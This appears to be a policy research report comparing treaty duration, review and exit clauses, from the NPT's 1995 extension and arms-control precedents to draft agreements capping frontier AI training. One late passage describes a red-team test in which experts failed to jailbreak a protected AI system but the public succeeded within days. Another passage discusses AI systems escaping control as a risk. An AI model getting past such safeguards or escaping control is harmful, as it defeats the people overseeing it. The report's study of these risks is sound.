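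A renewal date's leverage and the hedging it would have caused both depend on how likely governments think it is that renewal will fail. Call that probability p. Suppose the nuclear-weapon states would lose L if the treaty ended, and could remove that risk by giving up something worth K to them. They should make this concession if p × L is greater than K. Suppose a non-nuclear state would suffer harm D if the treaty ended while it was unprepared, and preparing would take resources worth c. It should start preparing if p × D is greater than c. The date therefore produces a concession without hedging only if p is above K/L but below c/D.

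With made-up values of K = 3, L = 100, c = 2 and D = 20, that range runs from 3 to 10 per cent. A state with a dangerous neighbour might face a harm of 100 instead of 20, and would start to prepare once p passed 2 per cent, before the nuclear-weapon states had any reason to concede. Its preparations would make other governments less confident that the treaty would last, which would raise p for all of them.

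Saudi Arabia, which worried about an Iranian bomb, was a state of this kind before 2020. That year, Iran could threaten only its own withdrawal, but under a rolling treaty it could also have campaigned against renewal for everyone. If renewal were automatic, most governments would probably have expected this campaign to fail, so they would have hedged little more than they did and Iran would have gained little leverage.

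Shorter terms would have increased both the non-nuclear states' leverage and the risk of losing the treaty. An American diplomat recalled in an ADST interview a proposal for ten-year periods with a vote before each, which would have brought a decision in 2005. That year's review conference failed after long arguments over procedure. A majority vote on extension would have been easier to reach than a consensus document, but failure to extend would have ended the treaty while inspectors were still investigating Iran.

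A second vote could also have helped the nuclear-weapon states. They could have lobbied small governments again, as they did in 1995, or asked for stricter inspections in exchange for their own concessions. The most likely result in 2020 was probably another package of political promises, perhaps with one or two firm dates. Such promises would have had some value, but they do not strongly support the claim that a renewable treaty would have led to much more disarmament.

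### The case for permanence

Diplomats quoted in *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension*, a collection from the Russian research institute PIR Center, argue that the 1995 decision avoided these risks and also freed the parties to work on strengthening the treaty. They say it made possible the thirteen disarmament steps of 2000 and the action plan of 2010.

Non-nuclear states obtained both agreements without an extension vote to bargain with, which counts against the idea that they could obtain nothing after 1995. But within two years the United States had abandoned some of the steps agreed in 2000, with no penalty under the treaty. Permanence kept Article VI on the agenda of every review but did little to make the five nuclear-weapon states act on it.

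The security argument for indefinite extension has a better record. InDepthNews' *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference in Retrospect* reproduces a text from before the decision, which predicted that it would lead more and more states to seek and acquire nuclear weapons. Since 1995, only North Korea has gone from treaty membership to having a bomb, and its dispute with inspectors began before the extension. In 2005, Rydell described compliance with the non-proliferation commitments as "overwhelming", despite the cases of Iran and North Korea.

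It is harder to show that permanence caused this. The treaty had also held up well during its first 25 years, when its future was uncertain. South Africa counted only two violators in that period. American alliances, export controls and the cost of a weapons programme also discourage proliferation. Permanence probably helped by removing one reason to hedge, but the record doesn't rule out that a rolling treaty would have worked equally well.

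Australia, Canada, Ireland and Sweden also argued in 1995 that permanence was the best way to promote disarmament. This has some logic, because a nuclear-weapon state is unlikely to give up its last warheads if other countries may soon be free to build their own. The nuclear-weapon states used the same argument. In *Statement of Jayantha Dhanapala*, Dhanapala, who took part in the 1995 conference, recalls their assurance that permanence was vital for the predictability they needed to achieve disarmament.

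Arsenals shrank for years after the extension, but they have begun to grow again while the treaty remains permanent. Predictability may be necessary for disarmament, but it was plainly not enough. Dhanapala had also worried in 1995 that governments would become complacent. In a 2003 speech published by the Acronym Institute, he said that complacency was "running rampant" and that many states saw the extension as a "done-deal".

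### The leverage that remains

Non-nuclear states can still refuse new obligations. An additional protocol on inspections is voluntary, and the nuclear-weapon states want every country to accept one. Brazil and Egypt have long declined to sign one, and both have pointed to the failure of nuclear-armed states to disarm. Refusing gives them something to bargain with, but it makes other non-nuclear states less secure, because their security depends partly on knowing what their neighbours are doing.

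Non-nuclear states can also block a review conference's final document, as some did in 1980, 1990 and 1995. But any party can do this, and nuclear-weapon states did in 2015 and 2022. The consensus rule suits governments satisfied with the status quo, because without a document, the treaty stays in force and Article VI still has no deadline.

Rauf said in an interview with Nosenko (2026), *The Verdict on the 11th NPT Review Conference*, that each review conference without an outcome makes the next one harder, and that the slow erosion of disarmament norms is as dangerous as a sudden break. He also pointed out that the non-nuclear states left New York with their legal obligations intact.

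Outside the NPT, the non-nuclear states can still use their numbers, as they did in the UN General Assembly for the treaty banning nuclear weapons and the annual conferences on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. But these efforts withhold nothing that the nuclear-weapon states need, and they rely on changing opinion about nuclear weapons.

Withdrawal is the strongest threat non-nuclear states have left, but it is also the hardest to use to press for disarmament. A government that left over Article VI would struggle to satisfy the withdrawal clause, and would face suspicion and probably the loss of nuclear trade. A large group could try to recreate the pressure of 1995 by announcing that its members would leave on a set date unless the five nuclear-weapon states met specific conditions. But the members would have to persuade each other to give up protections that most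 of them value, and some might begin to hedge as the date approached.

Frustration is still growing. *Disarmament in Retreat*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy figures, describes trust as weakening in Latin America, Asia and Africa. The governments that have threatened to leave, North Korea and Iran, did so in disputes over their own nuclear programmes. In 1995 a majority of the parties could have put pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states without anyone leaving the treaty. Now the states best able to use the threat of exit are those that other governments already suspect of wanting a bomb.

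## What happened to other treaties with end dates, exit rights or adjustable limits

Nobody can test how the NPT would have fared with a different duration clause, but other agreements have used different terms. Some had a fixed term, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had limits that expired in stages. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was permanent but let either party leave. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is also permanent, and its members can change its limits by vote. These cases are not a random sample, and several are famous because they broke down, so they are not a reliable guide to how often each design fails.

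### How common the clauses are

A random sample of treaties shows how common end dates are. Koremenos drew 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register their treaties. They date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that more than half have an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) puts the share at over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. *Networked Nonproliferation*, a book on the NPT's extension, cites her finding that about half of security treaties have a limited term, which averages five years. The NPT's first term, at 25 years, was five times as long.

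Exit rights are even more common. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70 per cent of the agreements in the sample had a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent had an escape clause, which lets a state temporarily set aside an obligation without leaving the agreement. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

Exit terms vary widely. At the extremes, according to Huikuri (2023), a member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, while the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Finke's (2026) paper on how an AI agreement might end, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. The NPT's three-month notice period is therefore shorter than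 those in roughly seven out of ten of these agreements. This is odd for a security treaty, because Koremenos found that longer notice periods are more likely where states are tempted to cheat (cited in Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*).

End dates seem to make agreements easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), which also used a random sample, found that governments bargained twice as long over agreements without a finite term as over those with one or with a short expected life. The link may not be wholly causal, since governments may reserve permanent terms for subjects that are hard to settle anyway. But the finding fits the NPT's history, in which a 25-year term was needed to win Italian and West German consent.

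An agreement that ends has not necessarily failed, and Koremenos gives coffee as an example. In 1962 exporting and importing countries agreed on export quotas for a limited period, because Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares and African producers, whose output was growing, did not. The members changed the quotas in new agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos counts the series as one lasting arrangement that ended because it had solved its problem. But in July 1989, with the last agreement about to run out, the members could not agree on new quotas and suspended the old ones, and the price of coffee fell sharply.

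These figures describe the terms governments wrote, not how well those terms worked. The sample also includes many routine contracts, such as American sales of surplus crops, in which, unlike in arms control treaties, neither side has much to fear from the other when the term ends.

### Fixed terms: New START and the naval limits of 1922

New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads, entered into force on 5 February 2011 and was to expire after ten years unless the two governments agreed to extend it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), they could extend it by no more than five years. Either could also withdraw on three months' notice. The withdrawal clause, quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), closely follows the NPT's.

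In 2016 the Obama administration briefly considered an early extension of New START but never raised it with Russia. The first Trump administration wanted a broader treaty that would cover more kinds of warhead and eventually include China. According to a news report archived by News Sniffer, it would extend New START only with preconditions, which Moscow would not accept. Russia had been offering an extension without conditions since December 2019. The government that was less worried about losing the treaty tried to use the deadline to get a better one, but ran out of time. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed to the full five years. The extension came on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired. With a different election result, it might well have ended then.

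The treaty did not allow a second extension, so it would expire on 5 February 2026. TASS, the Russian state news agency, dates the crisis from August 2022, when Russia told the United States that it was exempting its sites from inspection. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. On 21 February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty, although the text has no suspension clause. Washington called this legally invalid and then stopped sharing its own data. Russia said it would keep to the limits, but the two sides had lost the means of checking them three years before they expired.

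In September 2025 Russia proposed that it and the United States observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that the United States did not respond, and the treaty ended on schedule.

Neither the United States nor Russia is known to have built up its arsenal quickly in New START's last years. But in October 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by the US Congress recommended preparing to load stored warheads onto existing missiles. The treaty's limits would have prevented such loading on any large scale. China's growing arsenal was a large part of the commission's reasoning, so the treaty's end date does not fully explain the recommendation.

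American and Russian negotiators had missed a deadline before. Their 1991 treaty, START, had a 15-year term and expired in December 2009 before its successor was ready. For over a year neither country could inspect the other's forces, but that time they finished the new treaty. A series of fixed-term treaties works like the coffee agreements as long as both governments want the next treaty, and after 2022 they no longer both did.

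The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clearer case of countries preparing for a treaty to end. It limited the tonnage and guns of American, British, Japanese, French and Italian warships. Finke includes it in a survey of comparable agreements because it set numerical limits on ships not yet built. The treaty was to last until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its naval designers had already begun work on what became the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the ban on building them lapsed.

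This is very close to the behaviour that American officials warned Italy about in 1967. But Japan's leaders had turned against naval limits for their own reasons and might have left a permanent treaty too. Because the treaty had an end date, every admiralty knew when to be ready.

### Staggered end dates: the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal was politically binding, with no signatures and no withdrawal clause, but Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed it and made the UN's part legally binding.

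The limits on the number of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, lasted ten years. For 15 years, Iran would not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors would monitor its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines and mills for 25. The UN's restrictions on arms sales were to end after five years and those on missiles after eight. Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons and its commitment to stricter inspections under an additional protocol had no end date.

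Critics attacked the end dates before the deal was finished. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that nearly all the restrictions would expire in about a decade. Barack Obama conceded part of the point a month later, saying that by years 13 to 15 the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb might have shrunk almost to zero. His defenders replied that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits, that 15 years of limits was far better than none, and that Iran would still be bound by the NPT afterwards. The critics also worried about the NPT itself, because once the special limits lapsed, Iran could lawfully become "eight months pregnant", in the phrase Petrignani had used in 1967.

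In January 2018 President Trump demanded that the European parties help him remove the end dates from the Iran nuclear deal. They were willing to discuss what would follow the deal but could not change its terms without Iran. On 8 May he withdrew the United States, calling the sunset provisions unacceptable, and restored American sanctions. No important nuclear limit had yet expired. Iran had been keeping to the deal, according to the IAEA, and continued to do so for about a year. It then broke the limits in steps, exceeding the cap on its uranium stock in July 2019 and the cap on enrichment soon after. Enrichment reached 60 per cent in April 2021. If the United States objected that Iran might be free of the limits by 2031, its withdrawal brought this forward by about ten years.

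The deal also let any participant report a serious breach to the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could ensure their return by vetoing that vote. This power, known as "snapback", was due to end on 18 October 2025 along with the rest of Resolution 2231. The United States tried to use it in 2020, but nearly all the other Council members held that it had given up the right by leaving the deal.

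By the summer of 2025, Britain, France and Germany would soon lose the power to restore UN sanctions on Iran if they did not use it. Inspectors had lost access to Iran's enrichment sites after the June attacks. The three countries offered to postpone the deadline if Iran returned to talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran did not meet these terms, and on 28 August the three triggered snapback. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which the Security Council rejected on 26 September. The sanctions returned a day later.

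On 18 October Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had ended, and Russia and China agreed. The Europeans hold that the restored sanctions resolutions, which have no end date, are in force. The expiry date was meant to settle the matter, but it left the two sides with opposite views of the law. Without a deadline the three European governments might have waited longer to restore sanctions, though it is hard to know whether waiting would have helped.

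### Permanent, with a right to leave: the ABM and Paris agreements

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Under Article XV it had unlimited duration, and either party could leave on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events. The parties were also to review it together every five years.

By the late 1990s the United States wanted defences against small missile forces, such as one North Korea might develop. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and Russia refused. George W. Bush then suggested that both countries withdraw together, which Russia also refused. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. Finke quotes his public statement that the treaty "hinders our government's ability" to protect Americans from terrorist and rogue-state missiles, and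 adds that he cited the changes since the Soviet collapse.

The attacks of 11 September had happened three months earlier, but most of these reasons had built up over a decade. A government that the other parties cannot punish can easily find "extraordinary events" to justify withdrawing. This suggests that the wording of the NPT's withdrawal clause would do little to keep a determined major power in the treaty, whatever its effect on a weaker state with a complaint about disarmament.

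Nothing that happened during the six-month notice period changed the American decision to withdraw. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The two presidents signed the Moscow Treaty on reducing strategic warheads on 24 May 2002, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June. Russia renounced START II on 14 June, and the United States broke ground for missile interceptors in Alaska on 15 June. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

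The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change has a slower exit. A party cannot give notice until the agreement has been in force for three years, and must then wait another year. When Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, the earliest possible date was 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost. The United States rejoined within weeks of Biden taking office. Trump gave notice again in 2025 and had to wait only a year.

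The waiting period gave American voters a say before the exit had lasted long, but it did not make the government cut emissions in the meantime. The other members lost no security by waiting, because the Paris Agreement requires little of them. According to Finke, no other state has left.

### Limits that members can change: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans, that destroy the ozone layer. It has no end date, and a member can leave on a year's notice after its first four years under the controls. None has. Its unusual feature is a power to change the limits for everyone without a new treaty. UNEP's *Article 2*, the current text as published by the UN Environment Programme, lays out the procedure:

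1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technical and economic options.
2. A proposal to adjust the limits goes to all the members at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The members make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they may vote. An adjustment needs two-thirds of those present and voting, and this must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
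5. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, notifies every member, and the change binds all of them six months later unless the decision sets another date.

The double majority matters more than the two-thirds requirement. If 100 developing countries and 50 others vote, a proposal backed by all the developing countries and 25 of the others has 125 of 150 votes but still fails, because 25 is not a majority of 50. An earlier version of the treaty, published by UNEP, instead required the countries in favour to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, so a few large consumers could have blocked any change. The members replaced this rule with the double majority in an amendment that UNEP also publishes. The change gave developing countries as a group the same blocking power as the industrial ones.

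A state outvoted in step 4 cannot opt out of the adjustment and stay in the treaty. But members can adjust limits only on chemicals that the protocol already controls. To add a new chemical they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. At their 1997 meeting, members adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The United Nations notification lists the adjustments, which would take effect after six months, separately from the further changes.

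The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records the timing of one set of adjustments. The members adopted them in Vienna on 7 December 1995, the Secretary-General sent the notice in February, and the changes became binding on all members on 5 August 1996. Counting the six months' notice before adoption, the process took a little over a year.

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists rounds of adjustments in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, with more since. The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The 1990 adjustment required a complete phase-out by 2000, and the 1992 one moved the date up to 1996. The members have adopted every adjustment by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably helped, because a government that held out knew it might lose.

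The voting rule does not explain all of this. Chemical companies found affordable substitutes, and the industrial countries paid much of the developing countries' costs through a special fund. Nearly all the adjustments tightened limits, so the parties have never had to use the procedure to decide when it was safe to relax a major one. Ozone-depleting chemicals are also not weapons, so a country that used less of them than its neighbour was not put in danger from that neighbour.

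### What each side did as the date approached

| Agreement and date | The side that wanted a change | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, end of 1936 | Japan gave notice and designed larger battleships | Britain had two battleships ready to lay down |
| New START, February 2021 | The United States held out for a broader treaty until its government changed | Russia offered an extension without conditions |
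| New START, February 2026 | The United States let the treaty end | Russia, having stopped inspections, offered another year of limits |
| Iran deal, limits ending over 10 to 25 years | The United States left in the third year | Iran kept the limits for a year, then broke them |
| Iran deal, UN sanctions power, October 2025 | Britain, France and Germany used the power seven weeks before it lapsed | Iran refused their terms for a delay |
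| ABM Treaty, June 2002 | The United States started building two days after its exit | Russia signed a new treaty during the notice period and dropped START II after it |
| Montreal Protocol, no end date | Members brought phase-out dates forward | Producers moved to substitutes |

These cases give mixed support to the hedging argument of 1967. It fits the naval treaty well and New START only loosely. It doesn't fit the Iran deal, because Iran broke its limits after the United States left, and did so for that reason, not because an end date was near. The end dates hurt the deal much earlier, by giving its opponents in Washington a reason to abandon it while it was working. A critic of sunset clauses could say this proves the point, but the deal's opponents also objected to much else, including its failure to cover missiles, so a longer term might only have removed one of their arguments.

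Deadlines did lead to bargaining, as the non-nuclear states had hoped in 1995, and the side that minded the default outcome least had the advantage. In 2020 this was the United States, which could accept New START expiring. In 2025 it was the three European governments, because sanctions on Iran would return if the Security Council did nothing. But neither the United States nor the Europeans got the concessions they asked for. New START was extended unchanged, and Iran accepted sanctions rather than concede.

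The permanent treaties had no such scheduled crises, and the ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, twice as long as New START. Its weakness was that a party that wanted different limits could get them only with the other's consent or by leaving. Members of the Montreal Protocol could also change limits by majority vote, which is perhaps the main reason the protocol is interesting. It is unclear whether two nuclear rivals would ever accept being outvoted, and in a treaty with only two parties neither could outvote the other.

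The effect of a withdrawal also depends on the number of parties. When the United States left the bilateral ABM Treaty, the treaty ended. North Korea's withdrawal seriously damaged the NPT, but every other member was still bound, and most had neighbours they wanted to keep bound.

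## What draft AI agreements say about duration, review and exit

No international treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable systems that developers are building. In July 2026 Finke described efforts to reach one as "still in very early stages". Governments have set up talks, a UN forum and one regional convention, but none restricts how powerful an AI system may become. Researchers have drafted agreements that would, but the drafts differ on how long the limits should last, who could change them and how a state could leave.

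### What governments have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House, which promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council, which promised it "in November 2026". Apart from that date, the quoted wording contains no terms on duration, review or exit.

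The channel still needed rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, they had not settled the details by mid-November. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that they had scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations, so a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks.

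Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed this on television, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes it. A future president could easily decide that an unwritten understanding no longer applied once the leaders who made it had left office. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

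The UN process creates no obligations either. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve three-year terms, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. States can stop attending the dialogue, whose first two meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a real treaty with no end date. It covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but not national defence. A party can leave at any time without giving a reason, and its departure takes effect a little over three months later. This is easier than leaving the NPT, and it suits the subject because one member's departure does not endanger the others.

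### Three drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), from the AI company Conjecture, is the oldest of the three drafts compared here. It would ban AI training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, based in California, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods. The draft would cap training and ban research that makes AI more capable. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

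Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a similar cap and asks how it should end, but he does not draft a treaty.

| Term | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No clause | Unlimited | Five years, with an optional two-year extension |
| Regular reviews | At least once a year | Every three years | None specified |
| Who would loosen the limits | An agency that the members promise to negotiate | The Executive Council, or a technical body subject to its veto | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
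| Notice of withdrawal | Six months | Twelve months | Four months |
| Ground for withdrawal | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Duties of a leaving state | To explain its reasons | To give up large AI computing clusters and chipmaking equipment | None specified |

### How long the limits would last

Miotti's draft treaty has no duration clause, but it would in effect be permanent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members can end a treaty either as its own terms allow or by the consent of all of them, and this one has no terms for ending it. However, it would take effect after only two ratifications, so it might at first have only two members, and either could end it by leaving.

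The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues explicitly states that its duration is unlimited, in wording taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard it will be to make a superintelligent system safe. A pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk compared with the present race, but it might also be too short. Governments would also need time for other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The agreement would not prevent leaders from ending the halt early if they later decided that a shorter one was enough.

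This last argument depends on who has to agree. Amendments to their draft need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the limits, and the more cautious of the two could keep them in place unless the other left. Finke's agreement, by contrast, "should end after 5 years" unless the parties agree on something else, so a government that wanted the limits gone would only need to withhold its consent.

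He sets out the stages as follows:

1. The limits take effect, and the parties establish a new organisation.
2. During the five years the organisation proposes relaxation conditions, which would loosen the limits once met. They must address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption.
3. If the parties accept the conditions, the agreement moves to its next phase, and the cap rises in steps as the conditions are met.
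4. If they do not, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years, or they may end it.

The extension in the fourth step is not automatic. The proposal does not specify what happens if some parties want the extension and others refuse it, although the opening rule suggests that the agreement would lapse. With China and NATO's 32 members as parties, 33 governments would have to agree on the conditions. Finke foresees this difficulty and suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough, so that group would decide whether the limits ended for everyone.

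He says the parties should have the final say, rather than the organisation, because governments differ in how much risk they see, and conditions written by an independent body could be too lax for some and too strict for others. He does not explain the choice of five years or of two.

### Finke's criteria and grades

Finke judges each way of loosening an agreement by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition is met only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies are trying to satisfy it on paper or opponents are trying to keep the limits in place.
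- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, with evidence that all the parties trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
- **Precedent:** whether earlier agreements have used such a condition successfully.

He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He bases the ranking on the assumptions that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, that they expect large economic gains from it, and that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. He expects that parties more convinced of the danger would care less about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

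| Way of loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
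| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. For example, he calls the precedent for having no condition low in his discussion but grades it medium.

Finke rates a fixed time limit highly on verifiability, because anyone can check a date, and on precedent, because many treaties have one. He rates it poorly on accuracy, his most important criterion, because a date doesn't reflect the level of risk. He adds that developers who were confident the agreement would lapse could use its last years to prepare for a burst of training. The parties might then have to extend the limits to cover preparations, which would be harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know when to press governments over renewal. He still recommends a fixed term as a stopgap while the new organisation writes something better.

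The better alternative is progress in preparedness, the only type he grades high on accuracy. It covers research on making AI safe and society's ability to withstand what AI does. This progress is hard to write into an agreement as a condition. A council of experts could estimate whether lifting the limits would make human extinction more likely over the next 25 years, but a government might weigh unemployment against extinction differently and would be reluctant to let the council decide. The council could instead judge narrower technical questions, in the way mathematicians set prize problems.

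Narrow questions can have misleading answers. Finke describes a test in which people with good incentives spent some 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful material. None of them found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to public challenge, several people found such methods within five days. If a treaty had relaxed its limits because of the first result, the evidence for doing so would have failed within days of public access.

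The other types are open to manipulation. A government or company that wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause AI incidents. If the limits could lift only after a particular state joined a global AI project, that state could keep them in place by staying out. None of the treaties he surveyed specifies an achievement that would end it, so any condition of this kind would be new to arms control.

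The other two drafts include only part of this thinking. Miotti would let a future agency lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The same agency would do the research, so it would be judging its own work. The treaty also separately bans developing human-level AI or superintelligence, and the agency's power to lift the cap does not extend to that ban.

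Scher and colleagues list possible conditions in their commentary, including a safety research field with years of solved problems behind it, expert consensus that its methods work, and a globally monitored AI project. They leave the details open to debate, and their article on duration contains none of these conditions. They also cite a vaguer public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people. It called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", but did not specify who would decide when these conditions had been met.

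### Fixed limits that loosen by themselves

The interval between reviews matters more for a cap on computing power than it did for the NPT, because an unchanged cap permits more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. Both drafts set the cap at 10²⁴ operations. If the trend continued, that cap would after one year permit models that would have needed three times as many operations when the treaty took effect. The factor would be 27 after three years and 243 after five, when the cap would be equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start.

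Miotti deals with this by having the members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and expects them to lower it over time. But the draft has no voting rule for these meetings and no amendment clause. If changing the cap needed everyone's agreement, one government could hold up the meetings, as single governments have held up NPT reviews, and the cap would become weaker each year the meetings failed. The agency meant to take over this job would exist only after "good-faith negotiations", which have no deadline, like those promised in Article VI of the NPT.

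In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the research ban is meant to slow the improvement itself. A technical body could also adjust definitions and thresholds between the conferences held every three years, subject to a veto by the Executive Council. The conferences would only assess how the agreement was working. Scher and colleagues chose three years instead of the NPT's five because AI changes quickly, and they think the interval may have to be shorter. They also present the NPT's reviews as evidence that a treaty can adapt without formal amendment. That was a fair description of the reviews up to 2010, but the parties have not agreed on a final document since.

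Finke acknowledges that a cap would not stop AI from improving. His recommended terms include neither a yearly review nor a way to lower the cap during the five years. The limits could therefore become considerably weaker in effect before the organisation had finished writing the conditions for relaxing them.

Every approach to adjusting the cap gives someone power over the other members. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council could amend the agreement for everyone, while other members could only recommend changes. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found a recurring objection that a "club" of advanced states would divide the world into classes, as critics say the nuclear regime did. One of those works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American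 proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed to cement American dominance. It also concludes that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one nation's lead.

A permanent agreement makes these critics' objection stronger, though they were not writing about duration clauses. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead in AI, so China would have less reason to complain of a lock-in than countries such as India or Brazil, which might never get a seat on the council. Under the NPT, by contrast, an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it.

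### How a state would leave

All three proposals use the NPT's "extraordinary events" test for withdrawal. They differ sharply on the notice period, partly because Finke has different states in mind from Scher and colleagues.

Finke chooses a notice period with the state that leaves in mind. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and begins to build a data centre, and he argues that the members must be free to respond before it catches up. He sets the period at four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. This assumes that the members could not see the threat coming or prevent it, and that construction does not get faster. If construction did get faster, his reasoning would require a shorter notice period.

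Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult, because if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. During its twelve months' notice, a departing state would have to help inspectors certify that it could no longer develop dangerous AI. It would also have to place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it would still face "Protective Actions", ranging from sabotage to military strikes, if there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

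The authors say these duties go beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find. They justify the duties by citing North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building weapons despite sanctions. The duties would also address the problem Kranich explained to Petrignani in 1967, by preventing a state from using its membership to build up lawful capacity and then leaving with it.

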